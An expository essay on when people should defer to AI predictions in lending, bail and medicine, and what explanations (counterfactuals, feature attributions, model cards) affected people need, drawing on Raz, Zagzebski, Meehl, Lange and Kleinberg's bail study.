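# Deferring to AI judgement, and explaining AI decisions to the people they affect

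## What deferring to an AI system means, and who needs an explanation

Lenders, courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on decisions about individual people, and sometimes to make them. Most of these systems contain a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to predict something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Many of the best-performing models are so complex that nobody, including their builders, can follow how they turn an input into an output. People who act on the predictions therefore have to decide how far to rely on a model they cannot inspect, and people who lose a loan or a job interview because of a prediction may ask for an explanation that nobody has ready.

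A loan refusal involves both problems. A woman applies for a loan, and the lender's model scores her application using her income, debts, repayment history and the share of her card limit she is using. Her score is below the pass mark. A loan officer sees the score and refuses the loan. The officer and the lender together are the decision-maker, and the applicant is the affected person.

Whether the officer should have followed the score is a separate question from what explanation the lender owes the applicant. The officer may be right to follow a well-tested score while the lender still owes the applicant a reason. The lender can also explain in full detail a refusal that the officer should have stopped.

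### What counts as deference

To defer to a system is to accept its judgement because the system made it, without settling the question oneself. A loan officer defers to a model if its score is his reason for believing that an applicant is a bad risk. If he works through her file and reaches the same view on his own, he agrees with the model but does not defer to it. He refuses the loan in both cases, so an onlooker could not tell from the refusal whether he deferred.

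Consulting an AI system is weaker than deferring to it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) distinguish the two by what the person does with the answer. People hand over judgement when they adopt a chatbot's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or comparison of alternatives, but not when they only ask it for background information. They add that nobody knows how common this kind of reliance is, because most studies record what people intend or report, and few observe what people do. It is also easy to start deferring without noticing. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a system's suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep the final say.

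Delegation goes further than deference because it hands over the task itself. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define it as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. In the loan case, the lender would delegate if it removed the officer and let the model refuse people directly. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, found both arrangements. Some managers interpret scores using what they know about borrowers and local obligations, while digital lenders apply automated decisions to small loans at scale. Researchers use "delegation" inconsistently. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies it even to a user who merely leaves an AI's output unrevised, though "deference" is more exact for that case.

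Deferring is also different from obeying. Philosophers distinguish a theoretical authority, whose judgement is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates the first with a doctor giving a diagnosis and the second with a state setting a speed limit. Suppose a lender's handbook requires a refusal whenever the score is below the pass mark. An officer who thinks the score is wrong and refuses anyway is obeying his employer, not deferring to the model, whose judgement he rejects. He could not obey the model even if he wanted to, because a credit score is not an order. Similarly, McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) points out that a man who copies his neighbour's gardening is not obeying her, because she has not told him to do anything.

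*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) works through a loan application and concludes that the employee who deals with the customer often just passes on a decision whose logic more senior staff have fixed. In those cases, the senior staff, rather than the employee, deferred to the model. By setting the pass mark, they accepted its judgement for every later applicant.

An officer with the formal power to overrule may not be much better placed. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An officer who sees only a score has the formal authority to overrule it but little basis for doing so.

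Philosophers also disagree about how fully to accept a verdict, and Lange (2025) sets out the two main positions in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. On the preemption view, the verdict of a reliable authority should replace one's own reasons, so an officer who has the score would stop consulting the file. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one strong reason to weigh with the others, so the officer would still consider the file.

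### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Tomsett and colleagues titled their paper with a question because they thought no one can say whether a system is interpretable without specifying who has to interpret it. At least five kinds of people have an interest in the refused loan.

The officer wants to know whether to follow this score or overrule it. A doctor using a diagnostic system faces the same choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. The applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down, perhaps from curiosity, but more likely because she hopes to change the result. Her adviser or lawyer wants the same information but can do more with it, knowing which facts would matter to a court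 or an ombudsman. An auditor or regulator is less concerned with her case than with whether the decisions as a whole were lawful. The engineer wants to find faults, such as a model that relies on an input that happened to track repayment in the old data but will not do so in the new.

Engineers have benefited most from explanations of AI systems so far. In the interviews behind *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), people debugging models used explanations most, and organisations gave reasons for not showing them to the people affected by the decisions. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) likewise traces explainable AI, or XAI, to the needs of data scientists. An applicant may therefore receive a technical chart made for someone else. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists this among its examples of bad explanation.

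The interests also conflict. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts an organisation deploying a system, which may want to learn whether it cuts costs, with the people it affects, who want to learn whether it discriminates. Tomsett and colleagues note that lenders worry applicants will game the model if they understand it too well. Martens and colleagues list getting people to adopt the system as one purpose of explanations, but an explanation can achieve that without being of any use to the applicant.

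### Three purposes for the affected person

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes an explanation might serve for the applicant: justification, recourse and contestation.

Justification means showing that it is defensible to use this model for this kind of decision at all. It concerns the model's record across all applicants, its fairness, and the legitimacy of using it. Developers and lenders are responsible for providing this justification. Ordinary applicants can't be expected to test a model's reliability, so Huang and Grote compare their position to that of the public towards science, and say they are entitled to assurance that competent people have done the testing.

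Recourse is what a refused loan applicant can change to get a better decision next time, assuming the refusal was sound. In contestation, she demands that the lender review or revoke the refusal. This makes the two sides adversaries, because she suspects a mistake and the lender may prefer that she not find it. For Huang and Grote, information is useful for contestation if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. They also define contestation more narrowly than some writers, who include arguing about whether the system should be in use.

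Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "With $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan." This explanation is useful for recourse because it gives her a target, provided that she can reach it and the lender does not change the model in the meantime. It is useless for justification because it doesn't include how often the model is right. It is also of almost no use for contestation, because low income is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan.

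A one-sentence explanation may even hide a mistake in the data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her the ratio she needed, she can work out her own, see that she already meets the requirement, and complain. A sentence about some other input would not reveal the error. Since clerical errors can occur in any field of the record, no rule for choosing one sentence will reliably pick the one that exposes the error. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy: show Aisha the record and ask her to confirm it.

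Martens and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. The lender withholds another statement that is equally true of the model, that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. That statement offers her no recourse, but it would be extremely useful for contesting the decision. Huang and Grote conclude from cases like this that no single statement of this type can serve both purposes, because the inputs a lender may not use, such as race, sex or age, tend to be the ones a person cannot change. Their conclusion holds for discrimination, but Aisha's case is a partial exception, since the required ratio would have given her a target and exposed the error at once.

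They assume that the model decides alone, a simplification that matters for the loan. If an officer uses the model's score to decide, the applicant may also need to know what he did with it, because he could have misused a good score or made up for a bad one.

### The forms an explanation takes

Explanations come in several forms, all of which describe the system, but the reader may want something else explained. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The answers can differ because a model can predict well from inputs that accompany repayment without causing it.

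An **interpretable model** needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. One example is a paper scorecard that adds points for each year in a job and subtracts points for each missed payment. The officer could add up the points himself and show the applicant the sum. Some lenders may want to combine simple and complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) examines such hybrids, in which some borrowers get a fully explainable decision and others do not, and urges lenders to check whether that division follows protected characteristics.

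When nobody can read a model, the lender has to compute an explanation after the decision, called a post-hoc explanation. **Feature attribution** is one kind, and SHAP is its best-known method. SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among her inputs. If her score is 40 points below the reference, SHAP might assign 25 of those points to a late payment and 15 to her card balance.

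An explanation can change greatly depending on the group a person is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who has a recent serious late payment and is using 53 percent of her revolving credit. When she is compared with a broad sample of applicants near the pass mark, the late payment contributes most to the gap between her score and theirs. When she is compared, with the same record and score, with successful applicants who have payment histories more like hers and use 27 percent of their credit on average, her credit use contributes most.

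Readers can also draw conclusions that an attribution doesn't support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) shows people a chart of how each factor contributed to the score of Alex, a refused applicant, and asks, among other things, whether on-time payment is the most important factor for all applicants. The chart covers only Alex's score, so it doesn't show which factor matters most for other applicants.

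A **counterfactual explanation**, such as the $5,000 sentence, states which different inputs would have changed the decision. An algorithm produces it by searching for a version of the application that gets a different result while staying as close as possible to the original. The lender can run this search without examining the model's internal workings, and lay readers easily understand the result. But someone has to choose how to measure closeness and, because a single refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, which of them to present.

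A **general description** covers the system as a whole, not individual decisions. One format is the model card, a short document that gives the model's performance figures and the value judgements behind its design. *On the Impact of Explanations* used another format with its participants, a flow chart of the entire procedure, including the human who oversees it. General descriptions are best suited to justification. They tell an applicant how the lender decides, but not why it rejected her application.

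Lastly, a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can produce a **written rationale**. Some of these models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out that users often see only a summary of this text, or a label such as "analysing", and that the text may not represent the process that led to the answer. They argue that because the text reads like a person thinking, it encourages users to treat the system as a mind they could defer to. They would actively discourage asking models for reasons to show to users. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it does not claim that a chain of thought necessarily increases deference.

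There are separate disputes about whether any post-hoc explanation identifies what actually produced the score, and about what the law requires a lender to disclose.

### Why the two questions are linked

An explanation may make deference safe. If the officer can see what the score rests on, he has grounds to accept it when the basis is three missed payments and to overrule it when the basis is an address the applicant left years ago. But Shanklin and colleagues warn that a wrong explanation would lead him to rely on the system for the wrong reasons.

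Good evidence of reliability may make an explanation unnecessary. The standard way to test a model is to run it on new cases and count the errors. Huang and Grote observe that this does not require understanding how the model works. Lange accepts that trust depends on reliability and does not necessarily require transparency, but he thinks opacity makes deference riskier, because users may assume that an accurate system has already accounted for whatever they know.

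One of his conditions for withholding deference is that the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider. Checking this condition might still require some explanation. Suppose the officer knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. To judge whether the score already reflects this, he needs a list of the model's inputs, which is more than an accuracy figure provides but much less than an account of how the model reached her score.

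The officer also cannot rely on experience, which is how people normally learn to trust a machine. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take, whose owner notices and discounts the estimate. The officer finds out whether the borrowers he accepts repay, but not whether the woman he refused would have repaid, so he cannot judge from past cases how often the model turns away good borrowers.

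The applicant needs information about her own case. Proof that the model is right 95 percent of the time helps justify its use, but to get the refusal reversed she has to argue that she is among the 5 percent it gets wrong.

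## The case for deferring to the more accurate system

A loan officer could decide whether to follow the lender's model by comparing its record with his own. On the view this section describes, if the model is right more often than he is on similar applications, he should accept its score without adjusting it. Philosophers have argued for this as a general rule about authority. Psychologists had already spent decades counting how often simple formulas predicted what people would do more accurately than professionals did.

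### The preemption thesis

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea to explain when a government has authority over its citizens. According to his "normal justification thesis", quoted in Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by working it out yourself. Raz adds that the directive then replaces your own calculation. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes the standard example of a driver who accepts the law's authority and stops at a red light because the law requires it. She still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh either fact in deciding.

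The philosopher Linda Zagzebski reaches the preemption view by applying the same structure to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says you are justified in treating someone as an authority if you carefully judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself. The authority need not be a person. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS systems qualify, so a well-tested credit model could too.

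Keren accepts preemption but distinguishes laws from experts. A law can create a new reason; for example, nobody had to drive on the left until a law required it. An expert can only pass on good reasons that she already has, and if she has none, her word is misleading. By the same logic, a lender can order its officers to follow a score, but the order does not make the score better evidence about repayment.

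### The track-record argument

Raz also supplied the main argument for letting the authority's verdict replace one's own. He imagines someone who judges every case himself, compares his answer with the authority's, and gives the authority's answer some extra weight. His error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changes his mind, but stays the same in those where he still disagrees and acts on his own answer. His overall record is therefore worse than the authority's, and he can match it only by following the authority every time.

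Suppose an officer is right about 75 percent of applicants and the model is right about 85 percent. Over 400 applications, he would get 300 right and the model would get 340. If he follows the model on a randomly chosen half and his own judgement on the rest, he can expect 170 right answers from the first half and 150 from the second, for a total of 320, or 80 percent. If he follows the model on a randomly chosen share *w* of the applications, his expected accuracy is 75 + 10*w* percent, which is highest when he follows it on all of them (*w* = 1).

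The result is the same if he considers only the cases where he and the model disagree. Suppose each application is either a good risk or a bad risk, and the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The 400 applications then divide as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 255 | 45 |
| **Officer wrong** | 85 | 15 |

They disagree on 130 applications, and the model is right on 85 of them, or 65 percent. If the officer tosses a coin whenever they disagree, he again gets 320 right. Even if their mistakes were related, the model would be right on 40 more of the disagreements than the officer. It is right on 40 more applications in total, and the applications on which they agree add the same number to both totals.

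The argument assumes that the officer cannot tell the 45 cases from the 85, and critics of preemption dispute that assumption. If he can't, his confidence in a particular case is no help.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people do worse than rats because they refuse to always choose the better option. In the set-up Lackey describes, a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red light the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, and if the order is random, they are right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). An officer who follows the model on 85 percent of applications because it is right 85 percent of the time makes a similar mistake. If he randomly selects the 15 percent he decides himself, his accuracy is 83.5 percent.

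Lange, who ultimately rejects preemption, thinks the argument is especially attractive for AI. Some systems in narrow domains do not get tired, give more reproducible answers than people, and can improve much faster than a human expert. Lackey objects that the argument supports always following the authority but does not show that its verdict must replace one's own reasons. A person could keep those reasons and give the verdict enough weight to outweigh them every time. This distinction matters to philosophers of belief, but the officer would make the same loan decisions either way.

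### Clinical and statistical prediction

The track-record argument requires evidence that systems are more accurate than people. The oldest evidence comes from comparisons between "clinical" prediction, in which a professional combines the facts in their head, and "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction, in which a formula or table combines them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of expert judgement and statistical prediction back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole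 but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

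Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, collected about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By Grove and Meehl's later account, the statistical method did as well as the clinicians or better in all of them. Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but a reviewer found a statistical error in that study, which should have counted as a tie.

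His book led to decades of further studies. Grove and Meehl report a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 136 of these studies, which made 617 separate comparisons. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, for example 60 percent correct against 50 percent. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the professionals. The 8 had nothing obvious in common that would suggest a field in which people reliably do better. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well people did against the formula.

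The professionals also had an advantage in most of the studies, because they had all the information that went into the formula and more. The formula never had more information than they did. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reported the full analysis. Mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. A separate review of mental health predictions, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), drew on 67 studies and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

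These gains are modest, and nearly half of the studies in Grove and Meehl's count were ties. Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to use a formula, but it doesn't make the formula more likely to be right than a doctor with an equal record.

People seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study that compared a formula with psychiatric staff at predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. The formula's 30 inputs were largely psychiatrists' own impressions of the patients, and the researcher chose the weights by judgement. The formula correctly classified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve. The staff, judging as a group, correctly classified 52 and 49 percent.

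In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even "improper" models, whose weights nobody has optimised, beat professional intuition when the task is to predict a number from other numbers. He found that weighting every input equally works well. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, which predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In a sample of 30 happy and 12 unhappy couples, the sign of the answer matched what was known about 40 of the 42. The sample was tiny, but the example shows how simple a useful formula may be. Professionals can know which facts matter and still predict less accurately than the formula, because they weigh those facts differently from one case to the next.

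### The bail study

The early studies used short formulas and often small samples. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested a machine-learning model against judges who decide whether defendants go home or to jail while they await trial, using about 758,000 such decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law at the time required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, and did not allow them to consider whether he might commit another crime. The model therefore predicted failure to appear, using the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not his race.

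Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed a court date. But this does not prove that the model would make better decisions overall, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The judge may also have seen something missing from the data, such as relatives in the courtroom who promised to bring the defendant to his hearing. Two defendants who look identical on paper may therefore carry different risks, and the judge may have jailed the riskier one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Lenders face it too, because they cannot observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

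The researchers used differences between judges to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 defendants the lenient judge released. They can let the model choose the 10 riskiest of these to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released, since both groups come from similar sets of 100 defendants. The model's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

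To estimate the effect of letting the model rank every defendant, the researchers had to assume how the people whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. They first assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the model reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in missed dates. The gains shrank but did not disappear when the researchers assumed that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. They also found that the model could achieve gains while jailing smaller shares of Black and Hispanic defendants.

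Critics have objected more to what such models predict than to their statistics. *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018) argues that courts wrongly lump together defendants who flee, defendants who stay in town but avoid court, and defendants who miss a court date because they forgot or could not get away from work. A model trained on missed court dates predicts all three, although jail is a harsh response to forgetting. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth among New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences.

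Predicting rearrest instead would create a different problem. Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) points out that arrest records reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest, as well as who commits crimes.

Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that judges may have goals that the model ignores, and they checked some of them. Rearrests, including those for violent crime, also fell in their simulation. They could not check others, such as whether a defendant would lose his job or the care of his children. The study is therefore strong evidence that the model predicts missed court dates better than judges do, but weaker evidence that judges should follow it, because that also depends on whether missed court dates are the right thing to predict.

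### What a less accurate judge costs

Accuracy matters morally when mistakes can deprive people of their lives or liberty. The person who insists on his own judgement is rarely the one harmed by his mistakes. If a judge could jail 40 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates, but declines because he prefers to decide for himself, the extra people are in jail because of his preference. Grove and Meehl call some clinicians' behaviour in this area unethical.

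Dawes makes a similar point about fairness. He overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her because of "mere numbers", without an interview. She asked how they could possibly tell what she was like. Dawes replies that they couldn't, and that they couldn't have told from an interview either. An interview might have felt more respectful, but if it made the prediction worse, the department would have turned away better candidates.

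But the moral argument is about harm, and a count of correct answers does not measure harm. Suppose that a system makes 15 mistakes in 100 bail cases, all of which jail people who would have come back to court. A judge deciding the same cases makes 25 mistakes, all of which release people who then miss one hearing. The judge is less accurate but arguably does less damage. Real methods also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. The Illinois psychiatrists were better than Burgess's count at spotting successes and worse at spotting failures. Defenders of deference can compare the harm done by the mistakes rather than the number of them. The same argument then supports deferring to whichever does less harm, provided that someone is willing to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

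### Algorithm aversion

If it is right to follow the better predictor, people who refuse are making a serious mistake, and psychologists have studied how often they make it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict outcomes such as business school students' performance from their applications. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which in most of the experiments were their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

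The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. By the track-record argument, it may be worth allowing a small adjustment that makes the forecast slightly worse if the person would otherwise ignore the model.

Later work found that the aversion is far from universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People generally gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.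 This is a problem for institutions that rely on experts to use such advice well.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that one reason patients were reluctant to use medical AI was that they believed it would overlook what was distinctive about them. The more unique people considered themselves, the more they resisted it. This worry is also one of the main objections to the track-record argument.

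### Averages and individual cases

An accuracy figure is an average over many people, and the one applicant in front of the officer may be nothing like the typical person in the test.

Averages are useful for single cases whenever one has nothing better to go on. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) illustrates this with Russian roulette. If someone has to play once and can choose between a gun with one bullet in six chambers and a gun with five, the choice matters even though it is a single event. An officer who trusts his feeling about an applicant is also relying on a general record of how often such feelings have been right, which he has usually never measured.

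This reply works only if the model's average accuracy holds for applicants like this one. Suppose the model judges 88 percent of salaried applicants correctly but only 58 percent of self-employed applicants. If nine-tenths of applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed, its overall accuracy is 85 percent. An officer who judges 75 percent of each group correctly should follow the model for salaried applicants and his own judgement for the self-employed. He would then be right 86.7 percent of the time, which is better than the model alone.

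Defenders can treat this as an application of their view. Authority covers particular subjects, and the model is not an authority on the self-employed. If someone can reliably identify a class of cases that the system gets wrong more often than he does, he is the better judge of those cases. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of preemption that allows people to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. But an officer can only tell which groups the model is an authority on if the lender has tested it on each of them, and for small groups there may be too few past cases to test.

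Accuracy also depends on who was in the test, even when the system works equally well for every kind of person. A diagnostic system might correctly identify 90 percent of sick people and 80 percent of healthy people. If half of the people in the test are sick, it is right 85 percent of the time, and about 82 percent of the people it flags as sick are sick. If a clinic then uses it for routine screening, where 5 percent of people are sick, its overall accuracy falls only to 80.5 percent, but just 19 percent of the people it flags are sick. A doctor who defers to each positive result because the system is "85 percent accurate" would be wrong about four out of five of these patients.

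The population can also change after the test. In 2020 New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so judges there now decide whether to jail a different mix of defendants from the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' data. The estimated gains may no longer hold.

Defenders reply that human accuracy also depends on the population, since a doctor who moves from a hospital ward to a screening clinic may misjudge how common a disease is there. The choice should depend on whether the person or the system is more accurate on the cases at hand, so a fair test has both judge the same people. Grove and Meehl excluded studies that gave the professionals and the formula different people to judge, and some in which the professionals could skip hard cases while the formula had to predict for everyone.

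Many institutions that use AI have never run such a test on their own cases. Under the track-record argument, their staff should follow whichever judge is more accurate, but they don't know which is. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the conditions for deference. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question unusual results.

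## The case for weighing the system's output as one piece of evidence

An officer who cannot tell which of the model's verdicts are wrong does best by always following the more accurate judge. But sometimes he can tell, for example when an applicant brings a letter from her bank proving that a large debt on her record belongs to someone else. On the total evidence view, the officer should give the model's verdict a lot of weight but also consider the letter and anything else he knows. Lange defends a version of this view for AI, arguing that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

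### Lange's objections to preemption

One objection is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. Even excellent authorities don't know everything, and a person who drops her own reasons may drop one that the authority hasn't considered. Christoph Jäger's handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022) retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. Bocheński carefully calculated that he should make a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, told him to fly at 5,500 feet and go another way, and didn't answer when Bocheński asked why. Bocheński eventually did as he was told, but the story leaves open whether the instructor had considered his student's reasons.

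Lange thinks people are more likely to make this mistake with AI because they may assume that an accurate but opaque system has already taken their reasons into account. He gives no experimental evidence for this. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a model after watching it make mistakes, which seems to count against his view, although many users of AI advice never learn which answers were wrong.

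Another objection is that preemption can entrench mistaken beliefs. Lackey argues that someone raised among white supremacists will choose authorities by that community's standards and sincerely judge them reliable. If she follows preemption, she then sets aside the reasons that might have corrected her. Lange worries that AI systems can also shape what people read and believe, and so influence how people judge those systems. He adds that incoherence or broken professional rules can warn people that a human expert is failing, while AI systems lack such clear signs.

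Jäger replies to Lackey that an authority must actually be better placed to know, and racist leaders are not. He admits that this requirement doesn't stop people from choosing the wrong authorities. Lange's point about signs of failure also applies more strongly to the officer, who sees only a score, than to his employer, which can run the model on thousands of past applications and look for patterns in its errors.

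The last objection is that preemption leaves people without their own reasons for what they believe. A doctor who replaces her medical reasoning with the verdict of a system that gives no reasons has only the system's track record to support her diagnosis. If she deferred to a human colleague instead, she could at least partly reconstruct the colleague's reasoning, because they share medical training. Zagzebski replies that replacing reasons doesn't mean ignoring them, but Jäger doubts that people can keep good reasons in mind while ceasing to use them. He also points out that teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong, rather than swap it for the teacher's opinion.

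### What a person gains by keeping their own view

Jäger reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that two independent reasons support a conclusion better than one. For example, if the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's in the track-record argument's 400 applications, the officer and the model agree on 270, and the model is right on 255 of those, or 94 percent. On the 130 where they disagree, the model is right only 65 percent of the time.

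An officer who discards his own view has to treat every verdict as 85 percent reliable. If he keeps it, he can be more confident in the verdicts he agrees with. He would still follow the model in every case, because it is right in 65 percent of their disagreements, but he could send those 130 cases to a colleague for a second look. The benefit shrinks if he and the model tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

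### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange's rule is to defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. For example, the lender tested the model on personal loans, and this applicant wants to buy a shop.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as an audit showing that the model keeps underestimating people with seasonal income.
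- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the letter about the debt.

Suppose the model is right about only 58 percent of self-employed applicants. An officer who doesn't defer to it on these applicants should go back to the file and judge for himself, which may lead him to the model's answer anyway. If he automatically reversed its verdicts instead, he would be right 42 percent of the time. When two equally accurate authorities disagree on a yes/no question, each is right in half of those cases on average, so their disagreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't favour either answer.

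Lange argues that the conditions give a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on accountability or autonomy, because someone has to notice the exceptions. He also hopes that looking for exceptions will keep professionals in practice, but that seems less certain. The officer may get little practice at judging applications if exceptions are rare and he accepts the system's output in every other case.

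### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gives the classic example of relevant evidence that a formula leaves out. Meehl imagines an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation's prediction.

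The broken leg is a good reason to overrule because the fact is certain, its effect on the outcome is obvious, and the equation has no input for it. Few of the things that make a loan officer hesitate meet all three conditions. If an applicant seems evasive, he may have misread her, and evasive people may repay as often as anyone else. If he is worried about her high card balance, the model already includes that balance and probably weights it better than he would.

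The letter about the debt is much closer to the broken-leg case, because it shows that the model received false information, rather than giving the officer a reason to weigh the same facts differently.

### When overruling pays

For a yes/no verdict, it is possible to calculate how good the exceptions have to be. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *o* the share in which the person overrules it, and *q* the share of those overruled cases in which the system was wrong. Overruling swaps one answer for the other, so it corrects a mistake in a share *oq* of all cases and creates one in a share *o*(1 − *q*). Therefore:

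final accuracy = *a* + *oq* − *o*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1)

Overruling the model improves accuracy only if *q* is more than one half. Suppose the model is right on 340 of 400 applications (*a* = 0.85) and the officer overrules it on 80 of the 400 (*o* = 0.20).

| Share of overruled verdicts that were wrong (*q*) | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 | 48 | 81% |
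| 0.6 | 48 | 32 | 89% |

The second officer is very good. The model made only 60 mistakes, and he found 48 of them.

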